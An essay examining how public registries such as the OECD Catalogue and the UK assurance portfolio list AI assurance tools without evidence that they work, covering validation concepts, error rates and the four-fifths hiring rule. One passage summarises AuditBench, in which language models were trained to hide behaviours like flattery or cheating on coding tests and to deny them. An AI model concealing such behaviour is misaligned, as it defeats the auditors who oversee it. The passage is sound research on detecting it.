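# Appraising the evidence behind AI assurance tools listed in public registries

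## What public registries list and what a listing means

AI assurance tools are software, metrics or procedures for checking or improving a property of an AI system, such as fairness, robustness or interpretability (how far a person can understand why the system produced a given output). Companies, universities and public bodies publish them, often free of charge. There are now hundreds, so several governments and international organisations keep public catalogues, called registries, where developers and buyers can look for a suitable tool. Each tool has a listing, usually a short description with a link and a set of labels. The bodies that run the main registries take most of this material from outside contributors and do not test whether the tools work.

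AI Fairness 360, from IBM, is a typical fairness tool. According to the OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360* listing, it contains more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias. An employer whose model scores job applicants could use it to compare the share of women the model recommends with the share of men. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library for testing a model's robustness by attacking it. For example, a tester can alter an image slightly and check whether the model still recognises it. The OECD's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* listing also mentions attacks that corrupt the training data, copy the model or extract private information from it. SHAP, an interpretability tool, splits a single prediction into contributions from each input, so a bank could see how much an applicant's income raised or lowered their credit score.

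The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs its own registry. Its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes the intended readers as people who design, develop, deploy or procure AI systems, including those who only make decisions about AI or buy it for a company. DSIT also says its research found that industry wanted repositories showing which techniques exist. Many of these readers presumably cannot evaluate a fairness metric themselves, so how they interpret a listing matters a good deal.

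### How a tool enters and leaves the OECD Catalogue

DSIT sends readers who want more tools to a "one-stop-shop" kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. In the FAQ to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the OECD says that tools are not always easy to find and that it is "even more difficult to know which ones are the most effective". The Catalogue helps people find tools, but whether it helps them judge effectiveness depends on what checks, if any, the OECD makes before listing a tool.

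The Catalogue grew out of a survey of organisations working on trustworthy AI. An OECD working group analysed more than 75 responses, found them too varied to compare, and drew up a common framework for describing tools by features such as origin, scope, maturity and expected benefits. The Catalogue's present categories are still largely based on that framework. The OECD explains in *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* that the framework "is not designed to assess the level of quality" of an individual tool.

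Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD Catalogue, whether or not they made it. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, reviews each submission before publication. Some material comes from partners instead. Khullar's *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* describes how a UK database of AI standards supplies entries to the OECD.

The OECD collects much of the technical material automatically. It retrieves AI-related projects from GitHub, the main website where programmers publish code, and keeps only the popular ones. It measures popularity by stars, which work roughly like bookmarks, and forks, which are copies that other programmers make to work on the code. The FAQ gives two different thresholds. The OECD requires a project to be in the 90th percentile for stars and forks among projects for the same AI principle, according to the passage on automated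 submission. It describes most technical tools as popular GitHub projects in another passage, and there defines popular as the 99th percentile. Out of 1,000 projects, the first threshold would admit about 100 and the second about 10. The OECD does not explain the difference. The two figures might refer to different comparison groups, or one might be out of date.

Popularity is weak evidence of validation, meaning evidence that a tool does what it claims for a stated use. Code that thousands of people have copied probably runs, and its users have probably reported many of its programming errors. But a user who computes a fairness metric gets a number even if it reflects nothing that the affected people would recognise as fair, and the user can't tell this from the number alone. Stars also accumulate with age, and programmers can award them for reasons unrelated to assurance. The OECD's *SHAP*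 listing displays 18,389 stars and 2,777 forks but has no field for a study of whether SHAP's explanations are right.

ChatGPT then assigns some of the labels for imported tools: the AI principles a tool serves, its purpose, the lifecycle stage and the target users. The OECD states that a review follows "to ensure data quality". For metrics, the OECD draws on Papers with Code, a database linking research papers to their code. It again uses ChatGPT for labels such as the principle and the target sector, but does not mention a later review. The FAQ still named this database as a source in July 2026, although the original service had closed a year earlier, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*.

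Twice a year the OECD, with help from its business, civil society and trade union partners, encourages organisations to add new tools and update existing listings. It removes listings that nobody has updated for two years. This rule should clear out abandoned projects, but it doesn't take into account how well a tool has been tested. An untested tool can stay in the Catalogue if its maker edits the description every other year, and a stable, thoroughly tested tool could be removed because nobody updated its listing.

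Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, counted 938 tools in the OECD's Catalogue on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, which label an AI system as trustworthy if it meets certain criteria. The Catalogue's front page shows no running total, but contributors were still adding listings in late August 2026, so the number has probably changed. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that they used the OECD's labels without recoding them. Their finding that transparency is the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness, therefore depends partly on how ChatGPT and the reviewers sorted the tools.

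### What "vetted" can mean

The OECD's statements about its own checking are hard to reconcile. It says in its FAQ that the Secretariat vets submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", and it promises on its contributor page, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, to vet each submission before publication. Yet a disclaimer at the foot of the FAQ describes the tools and metrics as "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". The OECD also warns readers in its disclosures that neither it nor its partners independently check or guarantee that contributors' information is accurate, complete or valid. It asks contributors to verify their own entries.

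The contradiction can be partly explained by separating the submission from the tool. The Secretariat vets a text, and the disclaimer concerns the software or metric that the text describes. Some of the contradiction remains, because the disclosures also rule out independent verification of the information in the text. "Vetted" therefore seems to mean something like an editorial screen, in which a staff member checks whether the submission is complete, roughly on topic and free of advertising. The word "objectivity" fits this reading. In *Submit a use case to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, its guidance for people who want to describe their experience with a tool, the OECD asks for a neutral tone and no promotional language.

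Some listings suggest that even this screen is light. ART appears twice, once under its own name and once as the OECD's *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, with separate descriptions. The OECD's *mlr* listing is named after a general machine-learning package for the programming language R, but it describes LIME, a different program for explaining predictions, apparently because of a mix-up during import. Review missed these errors, which anyone who knows the tools could spot, so it is unlikely to detect a metric that gives misleading results. These few listings don't show how common such errors are.

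The screen for relevance is also loose, so a buyer can't assume that everything in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* checks AI systems. The summer 2026 listings on its front page include a red-teaming framework (a way of attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) and a program for detecting bias, which are assurance tools in the ordinary sense. They also include Amazon Nova Premier, which is itself an AI model; ALIA, Spain's public infrastructure for language models; and FlowMS, which looks for anomalies in the water use of Amazon's buildings. FlowMS may have qualified because the OECD's definition of a tool covers "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", and its principles include shared well-being and prosperity.

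### What the OECD asks a submitter to disclose

The general submission form has fields for a description of at most 80 words, the tool's background and objectives, at least one link, and a series of categories. A document prepared for a related call, the OECD's *Global Call for AI in Government* (2026), lists the options under matching headings. It has no field for validation evidence, failure conditions (circumstances in which a tool is known to give wrong or misleading results) or who paid for the tool's development or testing, though a few fields come close.

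| Field | What the submitter enters | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description | Up to 500 words, including any "results and impacts" | Possibly test results, if the submitter chooses to give them |
| Tool readiness | In development, project stage, published document, or implemented in multiple projects | How far people have adopted the tool |
| Benefits | Up to three expected benefits, such as "reduction in risk of failure" | What the submitter hopes for |
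| Tool type and lifecycle stage | Options include "technical validation" and "verify & validate" | Which job the tool does on an AI system |
| Relation to the tool (general form only) | The submitter's connection with it | Possibly a personal interest, though not the funding |

The options that contain the word "validation" are easy to misread. A submitter who ticks "technical validation" is classifying the tool as one that validates AI systems, which does not show whether anyone has validated the tool itself. Similarly, a tool whose readiness is listed as "implemented in multiple projects" may have failed in all of them. The full framework, set out in the OECD's 2021 paper *Tools for Trustworthy AI*, already lacked fields for evidence of performance and known failures, though it had fields for a tool's maturity, how its makers keep it up to date, and the resources a user needs.

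Users can attach use cases to a listing, which are accounts of their experience with the tool and can reveal its limitations. The OECD asks these users to describe both benefits and issues, and to compare the tool with any others they tried. Readers would learn a good deal if enough independent users did this, but several prominent listings have no use cases, including AI Fairness 360 and the second ART listing. SHAP has one, from the chip maker Nvidia, on credit risk.

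### The UK Portfolio and Singapore's AI Verify

DSIT's Portfolio consists entirely of case studies that organisations submit. It launched in June 2023 with 14, according to Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. Whittaker, of the same law firm, later counted 72 (*AI assurance techniques*), and the government's *Document type* index gives a total of 75. The Portfolio remains live, and DSIT updated its search page in April 2026.

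DSIT says that including a case study does not mean it endorses the technique or the organisation, a disclaimer similar to the OECD's. It says the aim is to show the range of available options. DSIT is less careful on its search page, *AI assurance techniques*, where it invites readers to find out "what effective AI assurance techniques you can use", although it has not established that any of them is effective.

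The case studies improve on the OECD's form by including a heading for limitations, but its usefulness depends on what the contributor writes there. In The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, the limitations are that the method needs varied expertise and considerable organisational capacity, and that suppliers may be reluctant to share information. These points would help a department plan its work, but they don't describe how an assessor could follow the method correctly and still approve an unsafe system.

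OECD's *FairNow*, a use case from a company that audits hiring software, describes an audit that used artificial job applications. It lists two shortcomings of this synthetic data, which may lack the variability of real applications and may lag behind changes in who applies. An auditor can act on these, for instance by repeating the test on real data. The same case study is in the UK Portfolio, and DSIT had announced that the OECD would feature the Portfolio's material. A tool that appears in both registries may therefore have gone through no more scrutiny than a tool in one.

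Singapore's government built a toolkit, AI Verify, instead of a catalogue. It combines process checks with technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Verify Primer*, 2023), and developers can run it themselves. At the launch in 2022, the government described the pilot as validating developers' claims about their systems, and warned that it could not guarantee a tested system to be free from risks or biases (MDDI, *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*). The warning is useful, but it concerns the systems under test and does not cover how often the tests themselves miss a bias or report one that is absent. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* was updated for generative AI in May 2025.

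### Listings as credentials

The OECD states in its disclosures that inclusion in its Catalogue is neither an endorsement nor a recommendation, but vendors have an obvious reason to present a listing as more than it is. Adversa AI (2024), which sells a platform for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, announced its inclusion in the "prestigious" Catalogue as a "recognition" and claimed that inclusion "signifies" that the platform aligns with the Catalogue's aims of fair, transparent, robust and secure AI.

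Holistic AI, which sells AI audits and governance software, made a similar announcement when the OECD accepted five of its products, calling them "approved tools". The Secretariat does review submissions, so "accepted" is accurate, but "approved" suggests a judgement about the products that the OECD expressly declines to make. The OECD makes this mistake easier by telling companies that their submissions "will be vetted". A company can repeat that to its customers in good faith, and customers who never open the Catalogue will not see the disclaimer.

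### The system, the tool and the evidence about the tool

Much of this confusion comes from failing to judge the AI system, the assurance tool and the evidence about the tool separately. In the employer's case, the AI system is the model that scores job applicants, and the assurance tool is the fairness metric that the employer calculates on the model's recommendations. Evidence about the tool could be a study in which researchers applied the metric to models with and without a known bias, and recorded how often it detected the bias and how often it raised a false alarm.

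A good score is evidence about the hiring model only to the extent that the metric is sound, and no number of good scores can show that it is. If the metric cannot detect some form of discrimination, every model that discriminates in that way will pass, and the growing list of passes will look like a record of success. A metric with this flaw can still be used in many projects, have a high star count and appear in a government registry.

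The OECD's listing for Amazon Nova Premier, an AI model, reports that the model was evaluated using an assurance tool, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, for risks such as weapons proliferation and offensive cyber operations. The listing includes no evidence on whether an evaluation under that framework would detect a dangerous model.

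## What it means to say that an assurance tool has been validated

A vendor who calls an assurance tool "validated" might mean that its programmers have tested the code, or that companies using it have ended up with fairer AI systems. These two claims need very different evidence. The word is also ambiguous in medicine. According to *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine*, drug companies may use "validation" to mean compliance with quality regulations, while other people use it to mean the quality of a sensor's measurements.

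When applied to an assurance tool, "validated" can mean at least five things. The table shows what each would mean for the employer who checks a hiring model with a fairness metric.

| Claim | In the employer's case | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The code matches its specification | The software computes the metric as its documentation defines it | A wrong number on data for which someone has worked out the answer by hand |
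| The measure captures the concept (construct validity) | The metric reflects whether the model treats women fairly | Good scores for models that treat women unfairly |
| The tool gives right answers on known cases | It flags models with a known bias and passes models without one | Many missed biases or false alarms |
| Intended users can operate it and read its output (usability) | A recruiter can run it and explain the result | Recruiters who misread the score |
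| Its use improves AI systems in practice (effectiveness) | Employers who adopt it end up with less biased models | No difference from similar employers who don't use it |

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next one down. Researchers who evaluate health sensors already distinguish some of them. In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) used "verification" for checks on the sensor, "analytical validation" for checks on the algorithm that processes its signal, and "clinical validation" for checks on what the result means for patients. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* reviewed published evidence under these headings and found that 69% of it reported clinical validation, 34% analytical validation and 19% usability or feasibility. A buyer who asked only whether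 a device was "validated" would not learn which of these its maker had shown.

### Correct code, unsuitable measure

Programmers test the claim about code by running the software on inputs for which they know the specified output. If the documentation defines a metric as the difference between two selection rates, and the software returns 0.15 for rates of 40% and 25%, it has computed the metric correctly. The test does not show whether the difference in selection rates was the right metric to use.

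*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a case where models predicted the wrong thing. Some US healthcare providers use models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. The programmes are meant for people with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict care costs instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, and in the US access differs partly by race. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. The software could have had no bugs and still produced these results. An assurance tool could repeat the mistake by checking only whether the cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups, in which case it might well pass the model.

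Jacobs and Wallach take their remedy from the social sciences, where researchers routinely measure things they can't observe, such as socioeconomic status. Such a thing is called a construct. A measurement model states how the construct relates to something observable, which forces researchers to write down their assumptions. Even height needs one. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*-th reading with a ruler is

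ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. Heights on dating websites are different, because men exaggerate more often than women and by a larger amount. Averaging over more profiles does not remove that error, and it would distort any comparison between the sexes.

The employer's metric has a measurement model too, though its documentation may not call it that. It equates unfairness with

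D = P(recommended | man) − P(recommended | woman)

This assumes, among other things, that male and female applicants are equally qualified and that the recommendation is the decision that matters. If the model recommends both at the same rate but steers women towards lower-paid posts, D is still zero. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that helps to locate such a failure. The scheme separates the background concept (everything people mean by fairness) from the systematised concept (the definition someone has chosen), the instrument, and the measurements it produces. A software test concerns only the instrument, but the employer's problem arose earlier, when someone defined "fair" as "recommended at equal rates".

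Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it:

- Face validity: the scores look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole of the concept and leaves out what doesn't belong to it.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same concept.
- Discriminant validity: it does not track some different concept, as cost tracked access to care.
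- Predictive validity: it predicts related outcomes that did not go into the measure.
- Hypothesis validity: it supports hypotheses of real interest about the concept.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using it are acceptable.

They also ask for reliability, meaning that similar inputs give similar outputs. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year, though the teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. But a measure can be consistent and still wrong. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) reports on an instrument that uses AI models to grade other AI models on nine dimensions. The dimension for skill in using external tools met the study's threshold for internal consistency, with a coefficient of 0.758. Yet scores fell sharply in a test condition where the experimenters had withheld all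 tools, because the grader marked models down for not using tools they did not have.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts arrests as if they were crimes, so it would probably agree with other programs that do the same. Likewise, two fairness libraries that compute the same metric will agree perfectly whether or not the metric is any good.

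Tests of convergent and discriminant validity are practical, at least for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied them to 56 benchmarks and found substantial problems in individual ones. The analysis needs scores from many models on many benchmarks, so makers of assurance tools would need comparable data from many tools run on the same AI systems.

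### The tool as a diagnostic test

If everyone agrees on the concept and knows which systems are faulty, one can count a tool's errors the way doctors count those of a diagnostic test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the standard definitions, which carry over directly. Sensitivity is the share of faulty systems that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of sound systems that it passes. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged systems that are faulty, and the negative predictive value is the share of passed systems that are sound.

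Take a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 AI systems of which 10% are faulty.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms are correct, or about 47%, so a regulator who acted on every alarm would be wrong slightly more often than right. The maker could still honestly advertise that the tool catches 80% of faulty systems and clears 90% of sound ones. Passes are correct more often, since 810 of the 830 passed systems are sound, or about 98%. But 90% of all the systems were sound before anyone ran the tool, so a pass raises the probability that a system is sound by only about 8 percentage points.

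The general formula for the positive predictive value, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and a share *p* of faulty systems, is

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

If half of all systems are faulty, 89% of the same tool's alarms are correct, but if 1% are faulty, only about 7% of its alarms are. The positive predictive value of a medical test also depends on how common the condition is. In an example from *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value of 82% when half the people tested have the condition, and 19% when one in twenty does.

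Makers often test a tool on a collection of systems in which faults are common, because they need faulty systems to study. The predictive value from that collection will be too high for a market where faults are rare, and the true share of faulty systems on the market is seldom known. Sensitivity and specificity depend less on how common faults are, so a registry should ask for both. Either figure is of little use alone, because makers can usually raise one by moving the alarm threshold, which lowers the other. A tool that flags every system, for example, has perfect sensitivity.

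### Where the right answers could come from

All of this requires some way of knowing which systems are faulty, which doctors call a reference standard. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that researchers have moved away from the older term "gold standard" because the standards themselves are open to doubt. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a case with a good reference standard, in which researchers tested a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina against the judgement of ophthalmologists. The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs. Few properties of AI systems are that well defined, but there are some substitutes for a reference standard.

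Planting faults is probably the most direct way to validate an assurance tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model with various auditing tools and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong, which the researchers could mark because they had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers had trained the models to have the behaviour and to conceal it, so a tool's hit rate on one kind of planted fault may not hold for another, let alone for faults that arise by accident. Every model in the main comparison had a planted behaviour,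 so the results resemble sensitivity, but specificity could not be measured without sound models on which to count false alarms.

Simulation works similarly. A tester can write a program that generates job applicants and hiring decisions according to a known rule, with or without a penalty for women, and check whether the fairness tool gives the right result. The weakness, which FairNow admitted, is that artificial applications may vary less than real ones.

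One can also validate a tool by waiting to see which systems cause harm. This tests it against real faults, but the record of harm is incomplete. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems before and during deployment, Srivastava (2026) warns that incidents are underreported and that observed harm is only a lower bound on true harm. A system that passed and has no reported incidents may therefore still be faulty. And if a company fixes or withdraws every system the tool flags, nobody finds out which alarms were false.

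Some properties have no reference standard. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Critics of COMPAS showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Where the groups' actual rates of reoffending differ, a system like COMPAS can't satisfy both definitions of fairness. A tester can check a tool against either definition but can't determine from data which one is correct.

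Qualities that cannot be observed directly raise a different problem. Mukundan and colleagues show that if two explanations predict exactly the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. Suppose a tool claims to check whether a hiring model measures diligence, and the only data are on how long past employees stayed. People also stay or leave because of pay and working conditions, so the data do not show how diligent they were, and there are no correct answers to compare the tool's results with.

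### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) defines usability as how easily particular groups can use a tool. A correct result doesn't help someone who misreads it, and in one of the evaluations the study reviewed, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model had done from the tool alone. Usability has been the main concern of evaluations of responsible AI tools, and it is reasonable to test because people tend to abandon tools they find difficult.

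A tool may be easy to use and still change nothing. Berman and colleagues describe a practitioner who easily checks a model with a fairness toolkit but finds it hard to act on the result within the team. Another finds a documentation template simple to fill in during a study but can't persuade a manager to allow time for it at work. Both would give their tool a good usability score. Ease of use can even do harm if people come to trust the tool too much. Some tools are also meant to interrupt developers' normal work, which users may not enjoy.

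Berman and colleagues consider a tool effective only if using it causes the desired outcome in a given context. They place efficacy, which is whether the tool produces the outcome under ideal experimental conditions, between usability and effectiveness. Their question for efficacy is "can the RAI [responsible AI] tool work?" and their question for effectiveness is "when used, is the RAI tool impactful?"

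AuditBench is close to an efficacy test, with an AI agent in place of the human user. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. A technique that alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent. Some tools found the right evidence and still didn't help. One picked up internal signals about programming competitions in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Accuracy on known cases therefore does not guarantee efficacy, even when the user is an AI agent.

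Efficacy does not guarantee effectiveness. A laboratory study usually has one person at a computer, without a deadline or a manager who wants to launch the product. To show effectiveness, researchers would have to compare the AI systems that teams build with and without the tool, ideally after assigning teams at random. This is difficult, partly because software keeps changing during a study. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run trials despite similar disruption, such as pupils changing class and schools closing.

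Conversely, a trial can show that using a tool is beneficial without showing that the tool is valid. For example, a team might run a poor fairness metric, argue about the result, and discover a real problem in its data that the metric had not measured. Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that when doctors diagnose better with an AI program in a trial, the result supports that combination of program, doctors and workflow, but does not show that the program's explanations are correct.

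### Recent frameworks that state their own evidence

Some framework developers have begun to say which of these claims they can support. Srivastava does so most plainly for R-BED, published in November 2026. An assessor using R-BED records each claim about an AI system, the evidence for it, who produced that evidence and when it expires. A software package implements part of the method, and its tests check that the code follows the specification. Showing that R-BED leads to better outcomes would require independent prospective validation, which Srivastava says "does not exist". Nobody has run the studies needed to test its seven hypotheses, one of which is that reviewers agree on their judgements more often than chance. The only worked example uses invented figures for a customer-service agent.

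R-BED's rule for calling a claim "supported" would still be useful to a registry. The status holds only for the stated population, versions, time window and conditions. If the claim is about a rate, the assessor must set the highest tolerable rate before testing, and the upper confidence bound of the result must not exceed it. In R-BED's invented example, the agent completes no forbidden refunds in 25 forced attempts, but the upper bound is 13.7%, above the 10% limit, so the claim stays unresolved. After the team adds a safeguard, 60 attempts without a failure bring the bound down to 6.0%. By the same arithmetic, a toolmaker who reports no false alarms on 25 sound systems has not ruled out a false-alarm rate of one in ten.

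Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, went further and tried their framework on real systems. Under the framework, an outside assessor interviews everyone from executives to end-users, grades the project's process and results on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and writes a report. The researchers, part-funded by the accounting firm PwC, applied it to a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people in all. They found believable problems. One end-user of the housing system had no way to learn what effect it was having, and a designer said a project team had built something nobody had asked for.

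This is limited evidence that the framework can find problems, because the researchers used the first system to develop the framework, and neither system came with a list of known faults, so they could not work out how many they had missed. They also collected no data on the systems' outcomes. Six outside experts expected the framework to be usable, but they based this on a ten-minute presentation. Kim and colleagues call their evidence "exploratory", and say that a true assessment of effectiveness would require a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

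Mukundan and colleagues propose the Validity Case, a written justification for each important claim that an institution makes about a person with the help of AI. The institution has to show that its measurements mean what it says they mean, and that the evidence supports the conclusion and applies to the people and setting in question. An assessor then reaches one of four findings: the claim has no defensible meaning, the evidence is insufficient, the evidence supports a limited use, or the evidence contradicts the claim. They did not write this for assurance tools, but a registry could apply the same four findings to a claim such as "this metric detects discrimination in hiring". Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of the Validity Case is untested, and add that producing more documentation would not show that it works.

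### Whether a tool can be valid at all

A serious objection to calling any tool validated is that, on one influential account, only the inferences people draw from scores can be valid or invalid. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts this account from the measurement theorist Kane. Validating an inference requires stating it, working out the conditions under which it would hold, and supplying evidence that those conditions are met. On this account, marking a tool itself "valid" in a registry would be a kind of category error.

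The healthcare case suggests that this is largely right. The same software's prediction of care costs may be a good basis for a hospital's budget but is a bad basis for deciding who needs care. A registry that validated the software for budgeting but displayed a general badge would invite people to use it to decide who needs care, without warning them that it hadn't been validated for that.

A registry can still provide useful information about validation. Some evidence applies to the tool itself, regardless of who uses it. For example, a test showing that version 2.0 computes what its documentation specifies holds for every user of that version. Sensitivity and specificity also carry over to a new population to some extent, if the setting and the reference standard are similar. Most buyers can't run their own validation study, so they need to know which uses other people have tested. Claims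 of validity are open to objection when they don't state a use, but a listing can state one.

This would be laborious for large libraries such as AI Fairness 360. Each metric has many possible uses, and most entries would have to remain blank. But a blank is more informative than a general claim of validity, because it shows the buyer that the registry has no evidence for that use.

An assurance tool can be validated only for a specific claim, population of AI systems and version of the tool. A registry entry might read: "Version 3.2 flagged 80 of 100 English-language CV-screening models with a planted bias against women, and 10 of 100 models without one." A bank that wanted to test its credit model could then see that this result did not cover credit models.

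## Validating fairness tools and recording where they fail

Some fairness tools measure a disparity between groups. Others try to reduce that disparity by changing the training data, the training process or the model's decisions. AI Fairness 360 does both. For a metric, a buyer needs to know how often it raises false alarms or misses bias, and how much data it needs to keep both error rates low. For a method meant to reduce bias, the buyer needs to see each group's outcomes and the model's accuracy before and after its use, preferably measured by someone other than the method's inventor.

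### The four-fifths rule

One of the best-known fairness thresholds comes from US employment law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disadvantages one group more than another, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, or adverse impact. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies issued common guidelines for detecting it (EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978)).

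The guidelines compare selection rates, meaning the number of people selected from a group divided by the number who applied:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

According to the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an official explanation of the guidelines, gives an example with hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indians. Dividing the other groups' rates by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian figure indicates adverse impact. A model that recommended 40% of men and 25% of women would have a ratio of 0.625.

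The agencies called this a "rule of thumb" and said they did not intend it as a legal definition. They said a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers or if a recruitment drive has made the applicant pool untypical. Their counterexample is an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record. If this excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, and the ratio of 0.94 easily passes the rule. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and with a large enough sample the agencies would treat this as adverse impact.

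Courts give the four-fifths rule less weight than regulators do. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argues that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that judges prefer tests of statistical significance. Even a significant gap does not decide the case, because the employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity.

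The guidelines may not last. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Disparate-impact claims would still be possible under Title VII. But a tool whose documentation presents 0.8 as the federal standard could soon be out of date, and users could not tell this from the software.

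### How chance affects the ratio

Suppose a hiring model treats men and women identically, and each has a true selection rate of 30%. In any actual batch of applicants the two observed rates will differ somewhat by luck. The logarithm of their ratio roughly follows a normal distribution, with variance

(1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂p₂)

where *p* is a group's true selection rate and *n* its number of applicants. With 50 applicants in each group, the variance is 0.7/15 + 0.7/15, or about 0.093, and the standard deviation is about 0.31. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, which is only 0.73 standard deviations below zero. Chance therefore puts the women's rate below four-fifths of the men's in about 23% of samples, and the men's below four-fifths of the women's in another 23%. The rule divides by whichever rate is higher, so both count, and the tool flags a perfectly even-handed model roughly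 46% of the time. With 500 applicants in each group the standard deviation falls to about 0.10, and the tool flags the model in roughly 2% of samples.

The opposite error also depends on sample size. The last column below is based on assumed true selection rates of 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.7.

| Applicants in each group | Flagged although the true rates are equal | Not flagged although the true ratio is 0.7 |
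|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 30% |
| 200 | 14% | 22% |
| 500 | 2% | 11% |

These approximations are good enough to show that the metric has no single false-alarm rate that a maker could advertise. The rate depends on the share of applicants selected as well as the number who apply. If the model selects only 5% of applicants, 500 in each group yield about 25 selections each, and the false-alarm rate rises back to about 42%. Many employers reject nearly everyone who applies, so this is probably common.

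The EEOC made the same point with an example from a small employer. If 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants are hired, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio of 0.75 fails the test. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies said they would not assume adverse impact from such figures without other evidence, a qualification that is lost when software reports only the ratio and a failed test.

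Sample size is therefore a failure condition that a listing could easily state. The maker would only need to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and apply the formula above, without running a new study.

### From guideline to software setting

Watkins and colleagues traced how a guideline for US regulators became a general-purpose metric. The original text describes what certain agencies will generally regard as evidence. In the 2015 computer-science version, a ratio of 0.8 or less *is* disparate impact. "Selection" for a job became any favourable outcome, and race, sex or ethnic group became any characteristic with two values. The comparison group also changed, from the group with the highest rate to the majority group.

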